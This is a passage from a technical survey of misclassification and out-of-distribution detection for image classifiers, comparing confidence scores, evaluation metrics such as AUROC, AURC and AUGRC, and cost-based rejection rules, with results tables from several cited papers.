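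In Zhu and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure lowered the AUROC for detecting errors in all six pairings of network and dataset, though very slightly in two of them. OpenMix raised it in all six. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 86.20% with ordinary training, 84.25% with outlier exposure and 87.45% with OpenMix. OpenMix's smallest gain, 0.2 points with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, is well within the variation between runs.

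So training on outliers does not necessarily make errors harder to find. But it may not be the best way to find them, since FMFP needs no outliers and had a lower AURC than OpenMix in all six pairings. *OpenMix* reports that its method also detects new classes, in response to earlier claims that no existing method did well on both tasks.

### Can a classifier recognise what is new?

Li and colleagues argue more generally that detectors built on a classifier of known classes measure the wrong thing, and that a better score cannot fix this. Training favours features that separate the known classes, so the network may never learn features that would reveal a new class, as when the Mahalanobis score failed to detect dogs. Scores based on logits have the same weakness, because the network computes its logits from the same learned features.

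Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks.

Li and colleagues also tested how well the features of larger networks trained on ImageNet separate ID from OOD images. They fitted a linear classifier to features from both kinds of image, although a real detector would not have the OOD images to train on, and tested it on held-out images. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. They treat the remaining error as a limit on every feature-based detector, but strictly it is a limit only on linear ones. A more flexible detector might find differences that a linear classifier misses.

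Detectors that use logit scores also reject ID images they should accept. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which can make a network uncertain about the label. The detector's AUROC was only about 60% when distinguishing these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images. The same uncertainty could help a misclassification detector, because a network is more likely to choose the wrong label when several seem to fit.

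Classifiers give other OOD images confident labels. Every logit score tested could barely distinguish pictures of striped textures from ID images. Across 14 networks and three collections of OOD images, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of these images.

A test on text is less convincing. The network classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, the detectors accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels, so its pairs are shifted inputs that the network might label correctly, and under the full-spectrum view the detectors should accept them.

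### The repairs that Li and colleagues reject

A developer might combine feature and logit scores, hoping that they fail on different images. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to MSP after putting both on a common scale. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. If a new class has the same features as a known one, neither score nor their sum can detect it.

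Outlier exposure improved results on most of their new-class tests for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but not on the one with handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on shifted images.

Another fix is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network handled bottles and cans well because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

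Bayesian methods and ensembles try to separate two sources of uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity of the label}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \Theta)}_{\text{uncertainty about the model}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $I$ is the information that the label would provide about them. The second term, called epistemic uncertainty, is high when plausible models disagree about an input, so many researchers use it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though new classes remain just as new. In their experiment, more training data made detection worse, until it worked only about as well as with a single ordinary network.

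The experiment made only the last, linear layer Bayesian. A linear layer has few parameters, so enough ID data can determine its predictions everywhere, including in regions that contain no ID data. A more flexible model might stay uncertain in those regions, so the result may not apply to every Bayesian method.

Larger networks and more varied training data helped, but slowly. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD images fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

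Li and colleagues also reject generative models, which estimate the density of the ID data directly. They give an example where ID readings follow N(0, 1) and OOD readings follow N(2, 1). The true ID density is the same at −2 and 2, although an ID input is far more likely than an OOD input to produce −2. Using this density to detect OOD inputs gives an AUROC of 86%. A wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns the highest densities to low readings and reaches the best possible AUROC, 92%. A better model of the ID data can therefore be a worse detector. In their experiments, deliberately worsening a density model of one network's features steadily improved its detection of images from ImageNet-OOD.

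They conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This estimate still requires examples of outliers or an assumption about them. Their experiment with the extra class shows what can happen when the examples are unrepresentative.

### How well the scores work anyway

The objection shows that these scores can fail, but not how often. Li and colleagues themselves observe that simple scores such as MSP remain among the best on recent benchmarks, but this only compares them with other detectors. Their average FPR95 of 66.5% shows that even a score that ranks among the best does not always detect well enough. Some absolute results are strong, however. Zhu and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 with FMFP and no outliers, had an AUROC of 98.08% and an FPR95 of 10.37% with the energy score. Training on ten varied classes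 evidently produced features that also distinguished most images in the six outside collections.

Results also improve with better networks. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's FPR95 was 83.2% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 56.2% for the largest one tested. Among 54 networks, those with higher accuracy generally had a higher AUROC, but above about 75% accuracy the training data made more difference. Some of the best networks had already been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Their training data therefore included classes that the task treats as new, so these results are weak evidence of how well networks detect classes absent from their training data.

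Success on a benchmark therefore depends on whether the network's features happen to distinguish the outliers in that test. A developer can check this for the kinds of outliers already collected, but not for kinds nobody expected.

### Improving both tasks in a vision-language model

The two tasks may conflict less in vision-language models, because broad training gives a network more features. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with CLIP in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*. Their method, FSMisD, learns CLIP's class descriptions from only 1 to 16 training images per class instead of using fixed phrases.

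The method makes its own difficult examples by taking several random crops of each training image and comparing them with the description of the correct class. It uses the closest match as an ordinary training example. It uses the poorest match, which may show only background or the edge of the object, as an example that should not receive a confident label. Training pushes this crop away from all the class descriptions and towards extra descriptions that belong to no class. Another loss term keeps the extra descriptions different from one another. After training, the score is the standard MSP over the known classes.

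The table compares FSMisD with CLIP, used without extra training, and with two other methods that learn descriptions. CoOp is designed only for accuracy, and LoCoOp is designed for OOD detection. The known classes are the ImageNet classes. The results for detecting errors use 16 training images per class, and the results for detecting new classes are averages over four other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, errors | FPR95, errors | AUROC, new classes | FPR95, new classes |
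|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no extra training | 66.72% | 69.69% | 81.52% | 90.66% | 43.56% |
| CoOp | 71.44% | 82.83% | 69.44% | 89.66% | 45.64% |
| LoCoOp | 71.02% | 82.03% | 70.75% | – | – |
| FSMisD | 72.01% | 83.07% | 67.65% | 91.30% | 39.08% |

CoOp shows the familiar conflict between the two tasks, improving error detection by 13 points but making new-class detection slightly worse. LoCoOp, though designed for OOD detection, was a little worse than CoOp at finding errors. FSMisD improved both tasks compared with the original CLIP, but CoOp achieved most of the same gain in error detection, scoring only 0.24 points of AUROC lower. FSMisD's new-class detection also got worse on iNaturalist, where FPR95 rose from 32.86% to 35.19%.

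The original CLIP may have done poorly at finding errors partly because Zeng and colleagues set the temperature to 1. With a thousand classes and similarities between −1 and 1, the softmax is then almost flat, so MSP mainly measures how far the best match exceeds the average match. This is useful for spotting new classes. At a low temperature, MSP depends more on the gap between the best match and the runner-up, which is more useful for finding errors.

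FSMisD uses the same score for both tasks, so its results show that training does not have to produce the conflict that Zhu and colleagues found. A score that is far from ideal for both tasks can improve on both. But the ideal rules for the two tasks still differ on some inputs, such as the sensor reading of 8, so no training could give that reading a score that is ideal for both.

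## Experiments that count every wrong answer, whatever its cause

A wrong label can do the same harm whether the picture shows a dog-like cat, a snowy cat or an aeroplane. Some researchers therefore put ID, shifted and new-class inputs into one test and count every wrong answer that a detector accepts. These tests measure how well an OOD detector works as a general error detector.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

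Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how safe a classifier would be if its OOD detector never made a mistake. They simulated such a detector by using the known source of each test image to accept every ID image and reject every OOD image. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors were on rejected images.

Their ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. With two networks, this gave 54 tests.

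Recall here is the share of all errors that the detector rejects. In the 18 tests with new classes, the detector rejected every new-class image, but its median recall was still below 0.93. The errors it missed were all on ID images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. Recall was even lower with altered images and adversarial examples.

These figures depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier makes 600 errors on 10,000 ID inputs. If 10,000 new-class inputs also arrive, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, so its recall is 94.3%. If only 100 new-class inputs arrive, it catches 100 of 700 errors, and its recall is 14.3%. Recall also depends on the classifier. Halving the ID errors to 300 would raise the second figure to 25% with the same detector. The median of 0.93 is therefore of little use for judging a system in which new classes are rare.

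When inputs are shifted, a perfect OOD detector rejects right answers as well as wrong ones. One CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues tested labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the images were brightened slightly and to 37.9% at the strongest level of brightening. If ordinary and slightly brightened images arrived in equal numbers, a detector that rejected all the brightened ones would catch 76% of the errors, but about 80% of the answers it rejected would be right. At the strongest level, it would catch 91% of the errors, and 38% of the rejected answers would be right. The standard definition of OOD doesn't specify how much brightening makes an image OOD.

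Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors on how well they found OOD images and how well they found errors, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. ReAct's benefits were clearer for finding errors than for finding OOD images. Zhu and colleagues had found that ReAct made errors on ordinary test images harder to find, but here many of the errors came from OOD images. For every method with an adjustable threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the best threshold for the test, which would be unknown in deployment.

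Judging a detector on errors also changes how a developer should build it. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat those images as familiar, but an error detector should not learn that inputs like them are safe. When the researchers left misclassified training images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. Precision, the share of rejected answers that were wrong, barely changed.

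### FD-Shifts: one test for scores from separate fields

Jaeger and colleagues built a larger comparison, FD-Shifts, to find out which existing scores catch errors of every kind. They included MSP and the entropy of the class probabilities, and also computed both with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. They took the largest logit and the Mahalanobis score from OOD detection. They also included three methods that learn a confidence score during training. ConfidNet adds a component that predicts the probability of the true class, DeepGamblers lets the network assign some probability to abstaining instead of to a label, and a method by DeVries and Taylor learns a separate confidence value.

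FD-Shifts tests networks on ordinary test images and three kinds of shift. Corruption shifts add noise, blur and similar damage. Sub-class shifts introduce unseen varieties of known classes, or images from new places, such as tissue slides from another hospital and wildlife photographs from new camera locations. For example, a network might learn the broad class "fish" without seeing any sharks and then have to label a shark. New-class shifts use classes held back from training or images from another collection.

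The table gives AURC in thousandths for three scores on a vision transformer network, which Jaeger and colleagues used with ImageNet pre-training. AURC values can only be meaningfully compared within a row, because the number of unavoidable errors differs between rows.

| Test | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
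| CIFAR-100, unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| House numbers, with held-back digits as new classes | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| Wildlife, with held-back species as new classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |

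No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. MSP, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on all shifts except those with new classes. The OOD scores did best when the new classes came from very different images. Jaeger and colleagues write that this advantage largely disappears when new classes resemble the known ones. The results in their table are more mixed, since the Mahalanobis score did best with CIFAR-10 images and held-back digits but worst with held-back species.

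For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong. OOD benchmarks reward a detector for accepting these images, which they wanted to avoid, but counting them as errors would have made it harder to see how well the detector handled new classes. These rows therefore still measure new-class detection separately from the detection of ID errors.

The term "softmax baseline" also covers two methods that can perform very differently. On slides from another hospital, the vision transformer's AURC (lower is better) was 62.5 with plain MSP but 304 with dropout. With held-back species, dropout was better, at 163 against 267, so a developer would need to test both on the shifts they expect in use. The baseline is also not always best. On the same hospital shift, but with a smaller convolutional network, ConfidNet had an AURC of 132 and MSP 143.

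Rounding may have put MSP at a disadvantage in earlier work. When a network is confident, its highest probabilities can all round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With the standard 32-bit precision, rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's scores on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC for errors was 85.9%. With 64-bit precision, the same network with the same answers had an AUROC of 94.9%.

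Averly and Chao found a similar pattern with ImageNet classifiers and five scores. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers on ID images, MSP accepted the fewest wrong ones for every classifier they tried. It was also generally best at separating right from wrong answers on shifted images. No score was consistently best for new classes.

### Twenty unconfident errors or two confident ones

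FD-Shifts uses AURC because a method can change the classifier as well as the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than MSP with dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. AURC, which reflects both effects, was 67.0 with dropout and 72.7 with ConfidNet, so dropout left fewer undetected errors on average.

A more extreme example shows how badly AUROC alone can mislead. Classifiers C and D each label 100 pictures. C makes 20 errors, all with lower scores than any of its right answers. D makes only 2, but both have higher scores than any of its right answers.

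| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 answers | 20 | 2 |
| AUROC | 100% | 0% |
| AURC | 0.022 | 0.094 |
| AUGRC | 0.0200 | 0.0198 |
| Errors accepted at 80% coverage | 0 | 2 |
| Errors accepted at 90% coverage | 10 | 2 |
| Errors accepted at 100% coverage | 20 | 2 |

C is the better choice if the system can pass a fifth of its inputs to a person. If it must answer more than 82% of its inputs, D lets through fewer errors. AUROC doesn't show this trade-off because it depends only on the ranking of right and wrong answers.

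AURC takes accuracy into account but still makes D look about four times worse than C, because selective risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted answers. If the picture with the highest score is an error, selective risk is 100% when the system answers only that picture and 10% when it answers ten pictures and gets the other nine right. AURC averages all these values, so among 100 pictures, an error with the highest score adds about seven times as much to AURC as an error in fiftieth place.

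Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose AUGRC to correct this. Jaeger is one of the co-authors, so the proposal revises a measure that he and his colleagues had recommended. It replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which divides by all inputs:

$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

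AUGRC is the generalised risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. An error with the highest score now adds only about twice as much as one in fiftieth place. For a classifier with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \, a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where AUROC measures how well the score separates right from wrong answers. If we draw two inputs at random, AUGRC is half the probability that either both answers are wrong, or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. For C, the first term is zero and the second is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. For D, the terms are 0.0196 and 0.0002. The two classifiers come out almost equal, which is reasonable when we don't know how many inputs the system may decline.

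The formula also shows that AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same, which is not guaranteed for AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and higher AUROC than a dropout-based score, but a worse AURC. Four confident errors out of 446 contributed much to the worse AURC. The images behind such errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify the effect of labelling mistakes.

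When Traub and colleagues repeated the FD-Shifts comparison with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets. Small differences in AURC are therefore weak evidence that one score is better than another. Selective risk is still the right quantity at a single, fixed threshold; for example, a patient may want to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. The objection is to averaging selective risk over all thresholds, as AURC does.

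### Do more robust classifiers rank their errors better?

A robust classifier makes fewer errors on shifted inputs. It would be more useful if its scores also better separated its remaining errors from its correct answers.

Averly and Chao report that they do. Across four shifted versions of ImageNet, classifiers with higher accuracy generally had a higher F1 score for telling right from wrong answers. F1 combines precision $P$, here the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall $R$, here the share of right answers that the system accepts:

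$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

However, F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector rejects nothing. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, an ordinary ResNet-50 network classified 36.2% of images correctly and a CLIP model 60.6%. If a system accepted every answer, recall would be 1 and precision would equal accuracy, so F1 would be 0.53 for the ordinary network and 0.75 for CLIP. The trend Averly and Chao found is therefore weak evidence of better ranking.

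Their results on ID images avoid this problem because the measure is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of right ones. More accurate classifiers generally did better on this measure. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included data augmentation and label smoothing. It was more accurate than many other networks but worse at detecting its errors, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that label smoothing harms the ranking.

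In FD-Shifts, the vision transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional network on most datasets. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the gain to higher accuracy and describe the two networks' ranking quality as similar. On house numbers, the transformer had higher accuracy (97.3% against 96.1%) but a lower AUROC for errors (88.1% against 92.9%). Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the transformer's remaining errors may have been harder to detect.

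Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each classifier with a perfect ordering of its own answers, in which every right answer scores above every wrong one. If accuracy is $a$ and coverage is $c$, the perfect ordering gives

$$\text{accuracy on accepted inputs} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \leq a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

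So a classifier with 80% accuracy could make no errors at 80% coverage and be right on 88.9% of accepted inputs at 90% coverage. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the classifier's actual accuracy on accepted inputs. Part of the gap is unavoidable when inputs are ambiguous, as some of the sensor's readings were.

On ordinary images, larger networks had smaller gaps. The gap grew as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and shift also contributed to the gap on tissue slides from another hospital. They conclude that under shift, declining to answer no longer leaves only the easy inputs.

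The size of the gap also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a gap that grows under shift doesn't by itself show that the ranking got worse. With random scores, accuracy on accepted inputs equals overall accuracy at every level of coverage. At 50% coverage, the gap is then 5 percentage points for a classifier that is right 95% of the time and 40 points for one that is right 60% of the time.

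AUROC measures this more directly because it does not mechanically depend on accuracy. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that one vision transformer, with MSP as the score, had an AUROC for errors of 87.8% on ordinary ImageNet images and an average of 85.4% over 77 shifts. The ranking got worse, but by much less than a growing gap might suggest. Almost all of these shifts were artificial corruptions, so the average is weak evidence about natural shifts.

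They also compared two versions of this vision transformer with the same architecture, size and pre-training data but different fine-tuning. On ordinary images, their AUROCs were 87.8% and 86.5%. The type of network and its pre-training therefore do not determine ranking quality, so a developer has to measure it for the version that will go into use.

### Confident errors

Many systems act automatically on confident answers, so a confident error can go unnoticed. Averly and Chao tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that misclassified every image in ImageNet-A, yet a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 81.5% of these. ImageNet-A is unusually hard because its makers selected images that classifiers mislabel with high confidence. ImageNet-R's images were not selected this way, and the threshold accepted 71.6% of them. The model classified only 36.2% of all ImageNet-R images correctly,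 so at least 35% were errors that the system accepted.

Shin and Kim tested whether OOD scores could find the errors that MSP misses. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors over the 77 shifts, all of which keep the ImageNet classes. ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 are convolutional networks, and CANARY is Shin and Kim's proposed method.

| Score | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
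|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.37% | 85.31% | 83.18% |
| Largest logit | 80.16% | 80.83% | 78.54% |
| Energy | 77.39% | 76.01% | 67.46% |
| ViM | 70.69% | 77.61% | 75.38% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.31% | 80.70% | 77.56% |
| CANARY | 85.45% | 85.76% | 84.06% |

All the OOD scores did worse than MSP, and the Mahalanobis score did worse than chance on the vision transformer. MSP also beat them on AUGRC, so its lead does not come from the extra weight AURC gives to confident errors.

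The features might still contain information that MSP leaves out. In the vision transformer, MSP reduces 768 features to one number. For any given image, small changes to the features barely affect MSP unless they lie at least partly along one particular direction. Most feature-based scores don't use this information because they mainly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which MSP already captures. In one experiment, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of all the training images raised a feature score's AUROC by 5.6 points, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points once Shin and Kim combined the score with MSP.

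CANARY therefore ignores the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its hundredth-nearest training image of the predicted class. A large distance suggests that the image is not a typical member of that class. The method turns this distance and MSP into percentile-based scores, $s_r$ and $s_m$, where higher means more likely to be right, and combines them as

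$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ on ordinary validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so MSP always counted for more.

CANARY matched or improved MSP's AUROC in 379 of 385 tests on five networks, and in the other six it lost at most 0.02 percentage points. The gains were largest for networks on which MSP ranked errors poorly, but they were small. For EfficientNet-B4, average AUGRC was 0.1553 with MSP and 0.1533 with CANARY, which means that accepted errors made up 15.5% and 15.3% of all inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. For this network, making fewer errors could help far more than ranking them better.

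To check whether a classifier's confidence scores could rank its answers better, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. In their experiments, averaging five separately trained networks gave the largest improvement, whereas temperature scaling made almost no difference.

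But CANARY cannot detect a shifted image whose features are typical of the wrong class, as Shin and Kim acknowledge. The same problem arose with the faulty sensor, where an A object gave a reading typical of a B. Detecting such an error requires information from another source, such as a second sensor.

### Which target should researchers use?

Guérin and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues, and Averly and Chao all argue that a detector meant to catch a classifier's errors should be judged on those errors. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy for catching errors. Researchers with labelled test images don't need a proxy, because they can check which answers are wrong. Guérin and colleagues also argue that the boundary of the training distribution is too vague to serve as a target.

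Averly and Chao judge detectors on the classifier's errors, so a detector should accept the shifted inputs that the classifier labels correctly and reject the ones it gets wrong. Full-spectrum evaluation requires the detector to accept all shifted inputs, which would be right if the classifier made no errors on them. Other researchers want to reject them all, but that would suit a classifier that always failed on shifted inputs, and real classifiers label some of them correctly.

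This target is also somewhat vague. Guérin and colleagues criticise the definition of OOD by asking whether a picture of a dog still shows a dog after extreme brightening. If nobody can tell, then it is unclear whether the label "dog" is an error. Judging detectors on errors removes the need to define the training distribution, but it still requires a correct label for every input.

The stronger case for keeping new-class detection separate is that some users want to find new classes for their own sake. A biologist might want photographs of unknown species in order to add them to the classifier. In the earlier example with 600 ID errors and 100 new-class inputs, a perfect error detector would give the biologist all 700 photographs, while a perfect OOD detector would give only the 100 that show new species. The error detector would be better for someone who wants to prevent errors, since the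 OOD detector would let through the 600 ID errors.

An error detector also gives no warning of a change that leaves the answers correct. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the classifier still labels the images correctly, the detector should accept them all. The hospital may still want a warning, in case the classifier later fails on a rarer disease.

Using errors as the target also makes methods that change the classifier harder to compare, because each version of the classifier has its own set of right and wrong answers. Whether an image belongs to a new class depends only on the list of classes, so the same test labels work for every classifier with that list.

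The dispute is partly about purpose. Jaeger and colleagues accept separate outlier labels in anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose errors could be counted. They object when a paper's stated aim is to catch a classifier's errors but its experiments test something else. A developer who wants both to prevent errors and to find new classes can measure the two separately, or weight each kind of mistake and combine them in one rule.

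The choice of target can change which score looks best, even on the same images. Averly and Chao computed FPR95 without the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, which let them raise the threshold and reject more new-class images. Every score improved, but MSP improved most and caught up with the more advanced methods. It had looked weak at detecting new classes largely because it had been required to accept images that the classifier got wrong.

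## Rules that reject errors and new classes together

The classifier mislabels the dog-like cat and the aeroplane, so a developer who wants to prevent wrong answers needs a rule that rejects both. Xia and Bouganis (2022) call this task selective classification with OOD data (SCOD) in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. Their OOD inputs all come from new classes.

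### Costs and the ideal rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give each of three mistakes a cost. Accepting a wrong answer on an ID input costs $w$, rejecting an ID input costs $c_{\text{in}}$, and accepting an OOD input costs $c_{\text{out}}$. The three costs add up to 1. The loss is

$$w \, P_{\text{in}}(f(X) \neq Y \text{ and } g(X) = 1) + c_{\text{in}} \, P_{\text{in}}(g(X) = 0) + c_{\text{out}} \, P_{\text{out}}(g(X) = 1)$$

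The formula has no separate term for the share of OOD inputs because the costs include it. If new-class inputs become twice as common relative to ID inputs, the developer accounts for this by doubling $c_{\text{out}}$ relative to the other two costs.

The ideal rule again follows from comparing two costs at each input. Rejecting at $x$ costs $c_{\text{in}} \, p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Accepting costs $w \, p_{\text{in}}(x)$ times the probability of a wrong label, plus $c_{\text{out}} \, p_{\text{out}}(x)$. If the classifier picks the most probable class, dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ shows that the system should reject when

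$$w \left(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}} \, \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal. It reduces to Chow's rule when $c_{\text{out}} = 0$ and to the density-ratio rule when $w = 0$.

For the sensor, suppose that $w = 0.5$, $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$. The system then rejects a reading when the two terms add up to more than 0.1.

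| Reading | Error term | New-class term | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | $4 \times 10^{-14}$ | Reject |
| 1 | 0.009 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | Accept |
| 2 | 0.0002 | $10^{-8}$ | Accept |
| 8 | $6 \times 10^{-15}$ | $5 \times 10^{7}$ | Reject |

The rule rejects readings between −0.35 and 0.35 and readings above 4.65. It rejects 4.2% of ID inputs and accepts 0.04% of new-class inputs, for a loss of 0.009. With only the new-class term, the system would accept the guesses near 0, and the loss would be 0.012. With only the error term, it would accept almost every new-class reading, and the loss would be 0.41.

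The rule does not help with the sensor fault that adds 3 to every reading. It still accepts the mislabelled A at a reading of 1 and, like the density-ratio rule, rejects many correctly labelled Bs. It rejects about 40% of the faulty readings, and 62% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 42% if the system accepted everything.

### Why a better OOD detector can be worse at SCOD

Xia and Bouganis found that better OOD detection often lowers SCOD performance, because scores such as energy improve OOD detection partly by ranking the classifier's wrong predictions on ID data closer to its correct ones.

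The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-200. It shows the share of wrong answers on in-distribution images, and the share of new-class images, that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of right answers on in-distribution images. The third column averages results over nine outside collections, and the last covers only ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones.

| Score | Errors accepted | New classes accepted | Similar new classes accepted |
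|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% | 58.9% |

Whether energy or MSP is better overall depends on the proportion of new-class images. The networks misclassified 19% of ID images, or about 190 in every 1,000. If 100 new-class images are added to 1,000 ID images, MSP lets through about 142 wrong answers in total and energy lets through 168. With 1,000 new-class images, MSP lets through 532 and energy 486. If accepting a misclassified ID image is as bad as accepting a new-class image, energy is better above about 420 new-class images per 1,000 ID images.

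SIRC (softmax information retaining combination) is Xia and Bouganis's own method. It combines a score $S_1$ that is good at finding errors, such as MSP, with a score $S_2$ that may reveal new classes:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

Here $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$, which is 1 for MSP. The system rejects an input when $C$ is low. One choice for $S_2$ is the residual with its sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar. The residual measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Another choice is the norm, the sum of the absolute values of the features.

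In SIRC, $a$ is set to three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on ID data, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation. For an image with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical ID images almost exactly as MSP does. The factor rises to 2 for an image three standard deviations below average, and to 21 for an image six standard deviations below.

This design limits the damage from a poor second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone did worse than chance. Adding it to entropy raised the share of accepted frames only from 17.6% to 18.1%, while adding it to the energy score, as ViM does, raised the share from 14.2% to 44.6%.

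But SIRC multiplies its two factors, whereas the ideal rule adds its terms. When the classifier is almost certain of its label, the first factor is close to zero, so SIRC rejects the input only if the second is very large. At a sensor reading of 8, the first factor is about $10^{-14}$. With a threshold that rejects ordinary inputs when MSP is below 0.8, SIRC would reject this reading only if $S_2$ were more than 33 standard deviations below average.

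### Putting estimates into the ideal rule

A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in the ideal rule with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two versions. The black-box version needs only ID data. It uses MSP in place of the top posterior and an existing OOD score in place of the density ratio.

Their loss-based version also learns from unlabelled inputs collected during use, which mix ID and OOD inputs. The network learns to classify the labelled ID inputs and to distinguish them from the unlabelled mixture. The second task yields the ratio of the mixture's density to the ID density. To convert this ratio into $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, the developer needs to know the ID share of the mixture. The ratio equals that share at any input that could only be ID, so a few such inputs are enough to estimate it.

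Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that the rule's loss approaches the lowest possible loss as both estimates improve. This guarantee has little bearing on the black-box version in practice, because the residual and the norm do not estimate a density ratio. Even if they ranked inputs correctly, their scale could be wrong, and the scale determines the second term's weight in the sum.

The table gives their results for a CIFAR-100 classifier with equal numbers of ID and OOD test images. Each figure is the penalty per accepted input, averaged over different rejection rates. An accepted OOD image is penalised three times as much as an accepted ID error. Lower figures are better.

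| Rule | House numbers | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
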